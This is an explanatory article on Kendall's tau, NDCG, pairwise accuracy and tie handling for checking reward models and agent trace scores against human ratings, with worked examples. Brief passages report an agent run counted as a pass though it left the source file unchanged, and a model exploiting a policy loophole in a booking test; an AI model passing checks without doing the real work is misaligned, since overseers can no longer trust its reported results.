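# Kendall's tau and NDCG for evaluating reward models, and whether trace scores track human ratings

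## Trace scores and what it means for one to track human ratings

Kendall's tau and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measure how closely one ordering of items matches another. Tau is a general statistical tool, and NDCG comes from search engine evaluation. Researchers now use both to check reward models, which are trained to give higher scores to AI behaviour that people, or an automatic checker, prefer. To check a reward model, people rate some pieces of AI work, the model scores the same pieces, and tau or NDCG measures how closely the two orderings agree.

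An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and using the results. A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one run. It contains the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* also includes handoffs between agents and guardrail checks. A trace score is a number assigned automatically to a whole trace, by any method.

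### One bug, five traces

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a trace. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, where an agent's fix counts as correct if the project's tests pass. One bug was in Requests, a library for fetching web pages. An agent running on the model GPT-4o handled it in 11 steps. It found the line that converts the request method's name to capitals, changed it, added a test for the bug, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its edit. The trace is the record of these steps, including the output of each command.

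Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace of a run from its outcome, using a flight-booking agent as an example. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Four more runs on the Requests bug also counted as passes, so a pass/fail label gives all five the same mark. Their scores on Sahoo and colleagues' scale of 0 to 100 differ widely.

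| Model behind the agent | Steps | Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 88 | Fixed the line, added a test, ran the tests, reviewed the edit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 67 | Fixed the bug after exploring more than it needed to |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 33 | Made an edit and stopped without testing it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 32 | Wrote a script to reproduce the bug and left the source file alone |
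| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 22 | Read and searched the code repeatedly with no clear progress |

It's odd that the GPT-5.3-Codex run counts as a pass, since an agent that leaves the source file unchanged has not repaired anything. Presumably either the tests or the record missed something, which the pass label alone would not reveal.

One practical reason to want such a number is to compare agents. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked eight models by the average score of their passing traces, none kept its pass-rate rank, and GPT-4o rose from eighth to third. That average covers only successful runs, 34.9% of GPT-4o's attempts, so it describes how cleanly a model works when it succeeds. When the scores were averaged over all attempts, with a small bonus for passing, GPT-4o came fourth.

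Developers also want to choose among attempts. In best-of-n selection, an agent produces n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which helps only if the score distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. Filtering training data requires the same distinction. Several public collections of coding traces keep runs mainly because they passed, so they would include both the aimless 34-step run above and the tidy 11-step one.

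The most demanding use of trace scores is reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to increase the score. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, argue that rewarding outcomes alone doesn't distinguish good intermediate reasoning from bad. Their reward model writes a critique of each trace and gives it an overall score, and they train agents on both. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends the less demanding use of scoring traces to find errors and to catch changes that made an agent worse.

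### Where the number comes from

A trace score can come from a reward model trained on preferences, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, or a fixed formula.

The training data for the first kind are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out as follows. If r(i) and r(j) are the scores of two items, then

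P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen item leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2.

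*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a model that scores a finished coding trace from 0 to 1 as a weighted sum over rubric criteria. The model is trained partly on preferences between whole traces. It can score two failed traces differently, for instance when one got closer to the faulty code.

Some reward models learn from outcomes instead. They train on single answers labeled correct or incorrect and learn to predict the label, so their output is a probability of success. One can also build Bradley-Terry pairs from these labels by treating every correct answer as "chosen" and every incorrect one as "rejected". The loss function is then the one used for preferences, but no person expressed a preference. So even when a score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, one has to check where the pairs came from to know whether it reflects human preferences.

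An LLM judge needs no such training. The developer writes a prompt with the criteria, then either adds one trace and asks a general language model for a grade, or adds two and asks which is better. A set of these pairwise choices can be converted into scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores directly to comparisons among coding traces of one task, using 20 of the 28 possible pairs for eight traces. Judges can lean towards whichever trace comes first, so careful studies run each pair in both orders.

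A fixed formula computes the score from countable features of the trace. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) uses one for traces with a correct answer. It combines length, repetition and confidence, and sets the confidence part to zero if the text contains words such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". The formula takes little compute and always gives the same trace the same score, but it also penalises sensible doubt, which a human reader might well count in the agent's favour.

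Sahoo and colleagues use a more elaborate formula. They merge several passing traces of a task into a map of known good routes, then measure how much of the map a new trace covers, whether the agent moved forward from exploring to editing to testing, and how often it doubled back. The version used for the scores in the table also adds 10 points for passing the tests.

Of these, only the reward model fully learns how to score from examples. The language model behind an LLM judge is also trained, but its developers did not fit it to this particular scoring task, and the criteria are in the prompt. Some developers do train language models specifically to judge. People write formulas by hand, though they may tune them on data. Sahoo and colleagues chose the four weights in one version of their formula by searching for the combination that best separated passing from failing traces in a pilot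 set of 278. Those weights therefore contain information about whether a trace succeeds, but not about what people think of it.

### Why evaluations compare orderings

A single score from a preference-trained reward model, such as 3.7, doesn't show whether a trace is good. The Bradley-Terry probability that one trace is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Scores of 5 and 3 predict the same choice as scores of −40 and −42. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the training pairs always share a prompt. Training therefore doesn't fix a zero point or determine how a score on one task compares with a score on another.

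A lead of 1 point means that the model puts the odds of an annotator picking the higher-scoring trace at about 2.7 to 1. This measures how reliably annotators choose one trace over another, not how much better it is. If one trace is only trivially better than another but everyone notices the difference, the model should learn a large gap. When one trace wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows without limit, so *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* adds a penalty on large scores, and the strength of that penalty helps to set the scale. A point of trace score therefore doesn't equal any fixed number of points on a human rating scale.

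Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change the order of a task's traces, so evaluations of reward models usually test whether the score puts traces in the right order and ignore the raw values.

The simplest measure of order is pairwise accuracy. It is the share of trace pairs that the score puts in the same order as the reference, such as a set of human ratings, counting only pairs that the reference places at different levels. For example, if people rate three traces of a task 5, 3 and 1, and a score gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the score correctly places the first trace above the other two but wrongly places the third above the second. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is two thirds. A random score gets about half of the pairs right.

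*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise accuracy to test reward models and LLM judges on 1,171 pairs of agent traces. The best LLM judge averaged 69.96% across the seven parts of the test, and the best reward model that scores one trace at a time averaged 69.21%. The two approaches therefore did about equally well on this test, and both were far from reliable. The meaning of these figures depends on who decided which trace in each pair was better.

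### Three claims that sound alike

A trace score tracks human ratings if it agrees with people's graded view of quality. People also say that a trace score "works" or "is validated" when they have shown only that it predicts success or that it agrees with another automatic judge.

Sahoo and colleagues have evidence that trace scores track success. On 1,815 traces, a passing trace had roughly a 77% chance of scoring above a failing one, which is pairwise accuracy with the test result as the reference. But success and quality can differ in both directions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking test and "failed" the test as written, though its solution was better for the user than the one the test's designers had in mind. An agent can also pass by stumbling into a working fix. By Sahoo and colleagues' formula, 10.7% of passing traces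 were "Lucky Passes" of this sort.

That 10.7% depends on the formula, though, and human readers might draw the line elsewhere. Sahoo and colleagues themselves class 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid but unusual. In one of these, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix, but the run scored 37 because its route overlapped little with those of earlier successful runs. I expect most engineers would rate that run well above 37, but this is a guess, because the study did not compare final scores with human ratings. Instead, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 individual steps as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. They agreed very closely, which supports the labels that go into the formula but does not test the final score.

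The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report belong to the second claim. A panel of three language models graded each trace from 1 to 5, and those grades decided which trace of a pair counted as better. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. Their agreement makes it plausible that the pairs have a right answer, but it does not measure how often the two people sided with the panel.

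An automatic judge may share the mistakes of the judge it is used to check. Wang and colleagues found that judges often favoured agents that made needless tool calls, and gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent repeated it exactly. If the panel that produced the reference labels had the same biases, a judge could score well by sharing them, even though a human reader would disagree with both.

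Testing the third claim requires people to read the traces and grade them more finely than pass or fail, because pass/fail labels cannot rank the five Requests runs. Asking people to choose between two traces is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the better trace was excellent or merely less bad. Anthropic treats human grading as the standard against which developers should calibrate model-based graders, but notes that it is slow and expensive. The expense probably explains why evidence for the first two claims is so much easier to find.

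### Six traces and two scores

Suppose six traces of one task, A to F, have human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and two trace scores, P and Q, each rank the six from best to worst.

| Trace | Human rating | Place under score P | Place under score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Score P gives the order B, A, C, D, E, F, and score Q gives A, B, C, D, F, E. The raters had no preference between B and C. Which score tracks the human ratings better?

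## Kendall's tau: counting correctly ordered pairs

Kendall's tau compares two orderings one pair of items at a time. Six traces make 15 pairs. For each pair, we check whether the score and the raters rank the same trace higher.

A pair is concordant if they do, and discordant if the score favours the trace that the raters put lower. If the two traces have equal ratings, equal scores or both, the pair is tied and counts as neither. Let C be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones. The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed the original measure, now known as tau-a, in 1938:

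tau-a = (C − D) / (number of all pairs)

For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A value of 1 means identical orderings, −1 means exact reversal, and a random ordering gets 0 on average. Ties cause a problem, because they stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator, so even a perfect match between two sets of ratings falls short of 1 if some ratings repeat. Kendall's correction of 1945, tau-b, shrinks the denominator to allow for this. If T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings and T_s the number tied only in the score, then

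tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h) × (C + D + T_s)).

The first bracket is the number of pairs that the score separates, and the second is the number that the raters separate. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a related measure from the 1950s, drops every tied pair:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

### Scores P and Q again

In the example, traces B and C are tied with a rating of 3. Score P ranks one pair in the wrong order (B above A), as does score Q (F above E). So for both scores, C = 13, D = 1, T_h = 1 and T_s = 0.

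| Measure | Calculation | Value for P and for Q |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (13 − 1) / 15 | 0.80 |
| tau-b | (13 − 1) / √(15 × 14) | 0.83 |
| gamma | (13 − 1) / 14 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 13 / 14 | 0.93 |

Tau therefore doesn't show which score is better. It counts every pair equally, so swapping the two best traces lowers tau as much as swapping the two worst. A developer who keeps only the top trace would prefer Q, because its top trace is rated 4 and P's is rated 3. Distinguishing the two scores requires a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, such as NDCG.

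The four values in the table also describe the same 15 pairs, yet they range from 0.80 to 0.93. If a paper doesn't name the variant, "Kendall's tau" could refer to more than one of these values, and the range gets much wider with more ties.

### Turning tau into a share of correct pairs

If there are no ties, every pair is either right or wrong. Let a be the pairwise accuracy. A share a of the pairs is concordant and a share 1 − a is discordant, so

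tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

A tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%. The best LLM judge in Wang and colleagues' test on agent traces ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, which is a tau of 0.40. The same result can sound respectable as an accuracy and weak as a tau, so it helps to convert between the two before judging a result.

When only the human ratings contain ties, the identity holds for gamma instead. For P and Q, 2 × 0.929 − 1 = 0.857. Ties in the score are harder to handle because they require a rule for how much credit to give when two traces have the same score but different human ratings. Three such rules are common, and each corresponds to a different version of tau.

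| Credit for a tied score | Pairwise accuracy | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | C / (C + D) | (C − D) / (C + D), which is gamma |
| Half credit | (C + T_s/2) / (C + D + T_s) | (C − D) / (C + D + T_s) |
| None | C / (C + D + T_s) | (C − D − T_s) / (C + D + T_s) |

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that ranks automatic measures of translation quality by their agreement with human scores, and it has officially used all three ways of handling ties. According to *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), WMT gave no credit for ties in 2010–2012, left them out in 2013, gave the equivalent of half credit in 2014–2016, went back to no credit in 2017–2020, and used tau-b in 2021 and 2022.

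### Judges that give the same number twice

The choice of rule matters little for a reward model that outputs long decimals, since exact ties hardly ever occur, but it matters a great deal for LLM judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded chat answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its accuracy was 67.6% with ties left out and 55.2% with half credit for ties, and its average tau-b within a prompt was 0.26. One could honestly report any of these three figures, and readers would form quite different opinions of the judge depending on which they saw.

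The rule for ties can also change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video. Some of them give ties on more than a quarter of pairs, and one does on 61%. When the benchmark leaves ties out instead of counting them as wrong, VisionReward moves from seventh place to second, and PickScore drops from second to fifth. PickScore has almost no ties, so it drops because other models' ties no longer count as errors.

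Counting ties as half correct is the natural choice if the score will be used to pick a trace, because it gives the accuracy expected when ties are broken by a coin toss. Leaving ties out measures only how reliable the score is when it separates two traces. That is useful, but it needs to be reported with the tie rate.

The judge can distinguish many of the answers it scores equally. When Landesberg showed it both answers at once and asked which was better, the tie rate on 7,000 pairs fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference did not, the judge picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when comparing them directly.

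Averaging grades is another, simpler way to reduce ties. A language model assigns a probability to each possible grade, and a judge normally reports only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared this with averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities. On a scale with 99 levels, GPT-4o tied on 20% of pairs when it reported the most likely grade and on 3% when it reported the average, rounded to the nearest level. A finer scale alone did not help GPT-4o, whose most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs when the scale had only nine levels. *IRPM* (2026) trains a reward model to write an assessment and then a grade. Averaging eight sampled grades per answer reduced its tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%.

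### Ties in the reference

Pass/fail labels have only two levels, so they produce many ties. Suppose five of a task's ten traces pass. Only 25 of the 45 pairs then contain one pass and one failure. A score without ties that ranks every pass above every failure has a gamma of 1 but a tau-b of only 0.75. If nine of the ten traces pass, only 9 pairs contain one of each, and a score that separates them perfectly has a tau-b of 0.45. Because tau-b against pass/fail labels depends partly on the pass rate, its values aren't comparable across sets of tasks with different pass rates.

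If every trace passes, as in the five runs on the Requests bug, all the pairs are tied and tau-b is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. People who average tau-b over many tasks drop the tasks where this happens. Deutsch and colleagues point out that a metric can therefore raise its average by giving the same score to every item in a group that is hard to order, which removes the group from the average. When they rounded the scores of Metric-X, a leading translation metric, into a few buckets, its average tau-b went up by a large margin, even though rounding only removes information.

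Human ratings have ties too, and more of them as the rated work improves. In the English–German data from the 2022 contest, professional translators marked errors in each translation, and 53% of the pairs got equal scores. In most of those pairs, the translators found no errors in either translation. Such a tie is informative, but none of the formulas above gives a metric credit for also scoring the two equally.

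Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the gap with six items whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives the four zeros equal scores but puts the last two items in the wrong order. Another scores the six items from 0 to 5, which orders the last two correctly but gives different scores to the four equal items. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. Gamma is 0.78 for the first and 1.00 for the second, despite the second metric's false differences.

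Their remedy is an accuracy over all pairs that counts a tie as correct when both sides have it:

acc_eq = (C + pairs tied in both) / (number of all pairs)

The first metric now gets 14 of 15 pairs right, or 0.93, and the second gets 9 of 15, or 0.60. For P and Q in the earlier example, acc_eq is 13 of 15, or 0.87, because neither score ties B with C.

On its own, this would be unfair to metrics whose scores have many decimal places, because they almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied whenever they differ by less than a threshold. It tries every candidate threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest acc_eq. The table shows the effect on three of the 18 metrics in the English–German comparison. GEMBA-GPT-4 is a prompted LLM judge, and MaTESe finds errors and adds up their severity.

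| Metric | Pairs it ties | tau-b (rank) | Ties counted as wrong (rank) | Calibrated acc_eq (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 is either the best of the 18 metrics or close to the worst, depending on the formula. Part of MaTESe's high tau-b comes from the loophole, since its average covers only 773 source sentences while Metric-X's covers 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X is ahead, 0.296 to 0.281. The column that counts ties as wrong has the opposite fault, because it rewards a metric for guessing instead of scoring two translations as equal. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its value from −0.459 to about 0.15.

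Calibrated acc_eq seems the fairest of the three, but its values can look better than they are. A constant metric that ties every pair scores 0.534 on this data, only 0.071 below Metric-X's 0.605. This baseline changes with the share of human ties. The tie threshold also doesn't carry over well between datasets with different tie rates, and it can make A tie with B and B tie with C without making A tie with C.

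*RewardBench 2* (2025) takes another approach, using some prompts that have several equally valid answers. It checks that all the valid answers score above the wrong ones, and that the gap between the two groups is bigger than the spread among the valid answers. A reward model can therefore get credit for rating two answers as roughly equal without giving them identical scores.

### Spearman, Pearson and comparing across papers

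Studies of trace scores also report Pearson's r and Spearman's rho. The three coefficients are closer relatives than their usual formulas suggest. As Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, set out, all of them follow from one expression. For each pair of items i and j, let x_ij be a measure of how far apart the two are in the score, and y_ij a measure of how far apart they are in the ratings. Then

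coefficient = Σ x_ij y_ij / √(Σ x_ij² × Σ y_ij²).

Using the raw differences gives Pearson's r, using differences in rank gives Spearman's rho, and using only the sign of the difference (1, −1 or 0) gives Kendall's tau. If there are ties, using the signs gives exactly tau-b.

Pearson's r depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so one extreme item can dominate it. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding a single distant point to noisy data raises r to 0.99, while tau is 0.82. Stretching the scores without changing their order leaves tau and rho unchanged, which suits reward models with an arbitrary scale.

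Neither Pearson's r nor Spearman's rho solves the problem of P and Q. Treating the places as scores gives a Pearson's r of 0.91 for both, because each swapped pair differs by one rating point. Spearman's rho seems to rank them correctly, at 0.90 for P and 0.93 for Q, but they differ only because P puts A between two traces with equal ratings. If the raters had tied D and E instead of B and C, rho would be higher for P by the same amount.

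The coefficients also have different typical sizes. Suppose scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve) with correlation r. The differences between two randomly chosen traces then have the same correlation r, and the chance that both differences have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That chance is the pairwise accuracy, so by the identity above

tau = (2/π) arcsin(r).

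The corresponding formula for Spearman's rho in a large sample is (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 69% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

If one paper reports r = 0.57 and another reports tau = 0.39, their scores may agree equally well with human ratings, but comparing the raw numbers would make the first look about 50% better. The conversion is only approximate for real ratings, which take only a few values and often cluster at one end of the scale, but it is still much better than comparing the raw numbers. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) notes that the formula for tau, unlike the one for rho, also holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions.

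Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) argue in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that the size of score gaps should count, because tau and acc_eq give a trivial reversal the same weight as a serious one. Their evidence includes a deliberately handicapped metric that scores a translation without using the original text, so it can measure fluency but hardly accuracy. It ranked sixth of 26 metrics under acc_eq. They propose instead computing Pearson's r on the score differences between translations of the same sentence, pooled over all sentences. The handicapped metric ranked 16th under this method.

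They also entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. The new measure ranked them first and second on English–German, while acc_eq ranked them fifth and eighth. This favors the new measure, assuming people are still the better raters. However, a single extreme score can distort it, and it requires the raters to use their scale consistently. Gaps between trace scores from a preference-trained reward model don't measure differences in quality, so tau remains the safer starting point for those scores.

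### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Reinforcement learning researchers had the same need before language agents became common. They want to know whether a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, matches what a person wants before training on it for days. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose.

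TAC has two main inputs. One is a set of trajectory pairs for which a person has said which is better, or that they are equal. The other is a reward function with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each trajectory gets a return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and the trajectory with the higher return counts as the one the reward function prefers. TAC is tau-b over the pairs that the person judged:

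TAC = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_r) × (C + D + T_h))

Here T_r is the number of pairs tied only in their returns. The person doesn't have to compare every pair of trajectories, but the preferences must not form a cycle.

Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function orders the other five of the six possible pairs correctly, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. That coefficient looks decent even though the reward function ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked.

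Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves TAC unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards whose effects cancel out over a long run, also leaves it unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of situations.

In the first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. To compute TAC, the researchers ranked 12 trajectories by the task's own measure of success, not by a person's preferences, and presented the result as an expert's ranking. The study therefore shows that people can use TAC, but it provides little evidence about whether human preferences are good enough to compute it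 from.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and chose the better clip in each. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function, and six of them could see TAC as they worked. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners could see TAC and 20% when they could not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups of six and five, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

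The same paper turns TAC into a training objective. Tau has no useful gradient because a small change in a return usually doesn't change the order. Soft-TAC replaces the sign of each difference with tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A pair that the model gets badly wrong then has little effect on training, whereas it has a large effect under the Bradley-Terry loss. This helps when the pair is mislabeled, but when the label is right, it makes the model's error harder to correct. On Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC reached 70% against 50% for the usual loss, a difference that could easily be chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced clearly faster laps, about 271 seconds against 278, using preferences that the researchers had generated from lap times.

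It is less clear how many preferences TAC needs. Muslimani and colleagues found in the grid world that values from 12 trajectories correlated highly with values from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which sampled from a pool of 400 preferences, found that TAC predicted which reward functions would train preferred agents only when the sample was large enough. The paper's main experiments had collected only 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds.

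A high TAC doesn't always mean that people were involved. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the simulator's built-in reward. All of these trajectories also come from games and simulated bodies, where a person can quickly judge a short clip, while a language agent's trace may take far longer to read.

### Tau-b on preference graphs

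*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses tau-b on rankings of single language model responses, not agent traces. It has 842 instructions, each with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone, and about seven responses per instruction. People, or a script where one was available, checked every response against every constraint. One response counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint the other satisfies and at least one more. The annotators then removed doubtful cases. The resulting preference graph has a clear order for some pairs of responses and none for others, and tau-b covers only the ordered pairs.

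When LLM judges were given the list of constraints to check one by one, the best, Gemini-3-Pro, reached an average tau-b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people who had not worked on the labels. Dedicated reward models can't use such a list, so it is fairer to compare them with LLM judges that also assess responses as a whole. The best of those judges, Gemini-3-Flash, had a tau-b of 0.513, while the best reward model reached 0.133. Reward models of that type rarely produce ties, so the identity applies, and 0.133 means that about 57% of the pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

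## NDCG: giving more weight to the top of the list

Scores P and Q each put one pair of traces in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is 0.83 for both. Their NDCG values differ because a mistake at the top of the list lowers NDCG more than a mistake at the bottom.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, based NDCG on two observations about people who read search results. A highly relevant document is worth more to them than a marginally relevant one, and any document is worth less the further down the list it appears, because they may not get that far. When researchers apply NDCG to agents, the traces of one task replace the documents, and human ratings replace the relevance grades.

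### Building the measure

NDCG first converts each human rating into a gain, the credit available for that trace. A common formula is 2^rating − 1, which turns ratings of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 into gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0.

Next, the trace score puts the traces in order, and each gain shrinks according to its trace's place i in the list. The usual discount is 1 / log₂(i + 1). Adding up the results gives the discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

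DCG = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1)

The largest possible sum, the ideal DCG, comes from sorting the traces by human rating. NDCG is the share of it that the score achieves:

NDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

For the six traces, the calculation looks like this. The sums use unrounded values.

| Place | Discount | Ideal order | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | A: 15.00 | B: 7.00 | A: 15.00 |
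| 2 | 0.631 | B: 4.42 | A: 9.46 | B: 4.42 |
| 3 | 0.500 | C: 3.50 | C: 3.50 | C: 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.431 | D: 1.29 | D: 1.29 | D: 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.387 | E: 0.39 | E: 0.39 | F: 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.356 | F: 0.00 | F: 0.00 | E: 0.36 |
| Sum | | 24.60 | 21.64 | 24.56 |
| NDCG | | 1 | 0.880 | 0.999 |

Q is clearly ahead. It loses almost nothing by swapping E and F, while P loses 12% by putting B above A.

Many papers report NDCG@k, which counts only the first k places in both sums. P has an NDCG@1 of 0.47 and an NDCG@3 of 0.87. Q scores 1 on both because its only mistake is below the top three places.

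Small differences in the discount can reverse the result. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided by the logarithm of i itself, and since log 1 is 0, they began discounting only at the place equal to the logarithm's base. They suggested base 2 to model an impatient reader and base 10 for a patient one. With base 2, the first two places both count in full, so swapping A and B doesn't change the score. P then scores 1.000 and Q 0.998. If a paper reports "NDCG" without a formula, readers can't tell which discount produced the score.

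Printed formulas also need checking. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) ranks N responses to a prompt and divides each gain by log₂(N − rank + 1). The gain of the response ranked N is then divided by log₂ 1, which is zero, whether N is the best rank or the worst. The paper reports finite results, so the formula is presumably a misprint for log₂(N − rank + 2), with N as the best rank.

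### No natural zero

A tau of 0 means that a score does no better than a random order. The average NDCG of a random order, however, varies from list to list. In this example, each place in a random order has an expected gain of 33/6 = 5.5. The six discounts add up to 3.305, so the average DCG is 5.5 × 3.305 = 18.18, and the average NDCG is 18.18 / 24.60 = 0.74. Even ranking the traces from worst to best gives an NDCG of 0.54.

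An NDCG of 0.85 on this task is therefore a little over 40% of the way from random to perfect. If the gain were the plain rating instead of 2^rating − 1, a random order would average 0.83, and 0.85 would be barely better than chance.

The random baseline also differs between tasks. A random order of ten traces has an average NDCG of 0.96 if people rated nine of them 4 and one 0, but 0.45 if they rated one 4 and nine 0. When researchers average NDCG over tasks, the result therefore depends heavily on how many good traces the tasks contain.

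The remedy is to subtract the baseline:

corrected NDCG = (NDCG − random) / (1 − random)

With this correction, 0 means a random ranking and 1 means a perfect one. *Compound virtual screening by learning-to-rank with gradient boosting decision tree* (2022), which ranks chemical compounds, proposed an equivalent formula to get this scale. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) use the correction to test whether language models can predict which genes matter in a lab experiment. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a corrected NDCG@100 of 0.157, much closer to random than to perfect.

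On the six traces, the corrected values are 0.54 for P and 0.995 for Q. The reversed order gets −0.78. The lowest possible value isn't −1, and it varies from task to task.

The correction fails when all the traces have the same rating. If that rating has a positive gain, every order gets an NDCG of 1, and the corrected value is zero divided by zero. If the gain is 0, plain NDCG is undefined too. De Brouwer and colleagues set it to zero in that case. For agents, this rule would lower a score's average whenever all the attempts at a task were worthless, even though no score could have ordered them better. It makes more sense to leave such tasks out and report how many there were.

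With k = 1 and the plain rating as the gain, the corrected formula becomes very simple:

(rating of the chosen trace − average rating) / (best rating − average rating)

This is the share of the possible improvement over a random trace that a developer gets by keeping the top-scored one. Landesberg calls it recovery and computes it from averages over all prompts. It is (3 − 2.17) / (4 − 2.17) = 0.45 for P and 1 for Q.

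### Long lists

The baseline rises as lists get longer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that NDCG with the logarithmic discount approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows, assuming the items are drawn independently from one population.

This happens because the logarithm grows slowly. In a list of a million items, the discount at place 500,000 is only about 5% larger than at the end. Nearly all places have almost the same weight, so the order hardly affects the sum. The table shows the effect when half the traces pass, with a gain of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

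| Traces in the list | NDCG of a random order | NDCG of the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
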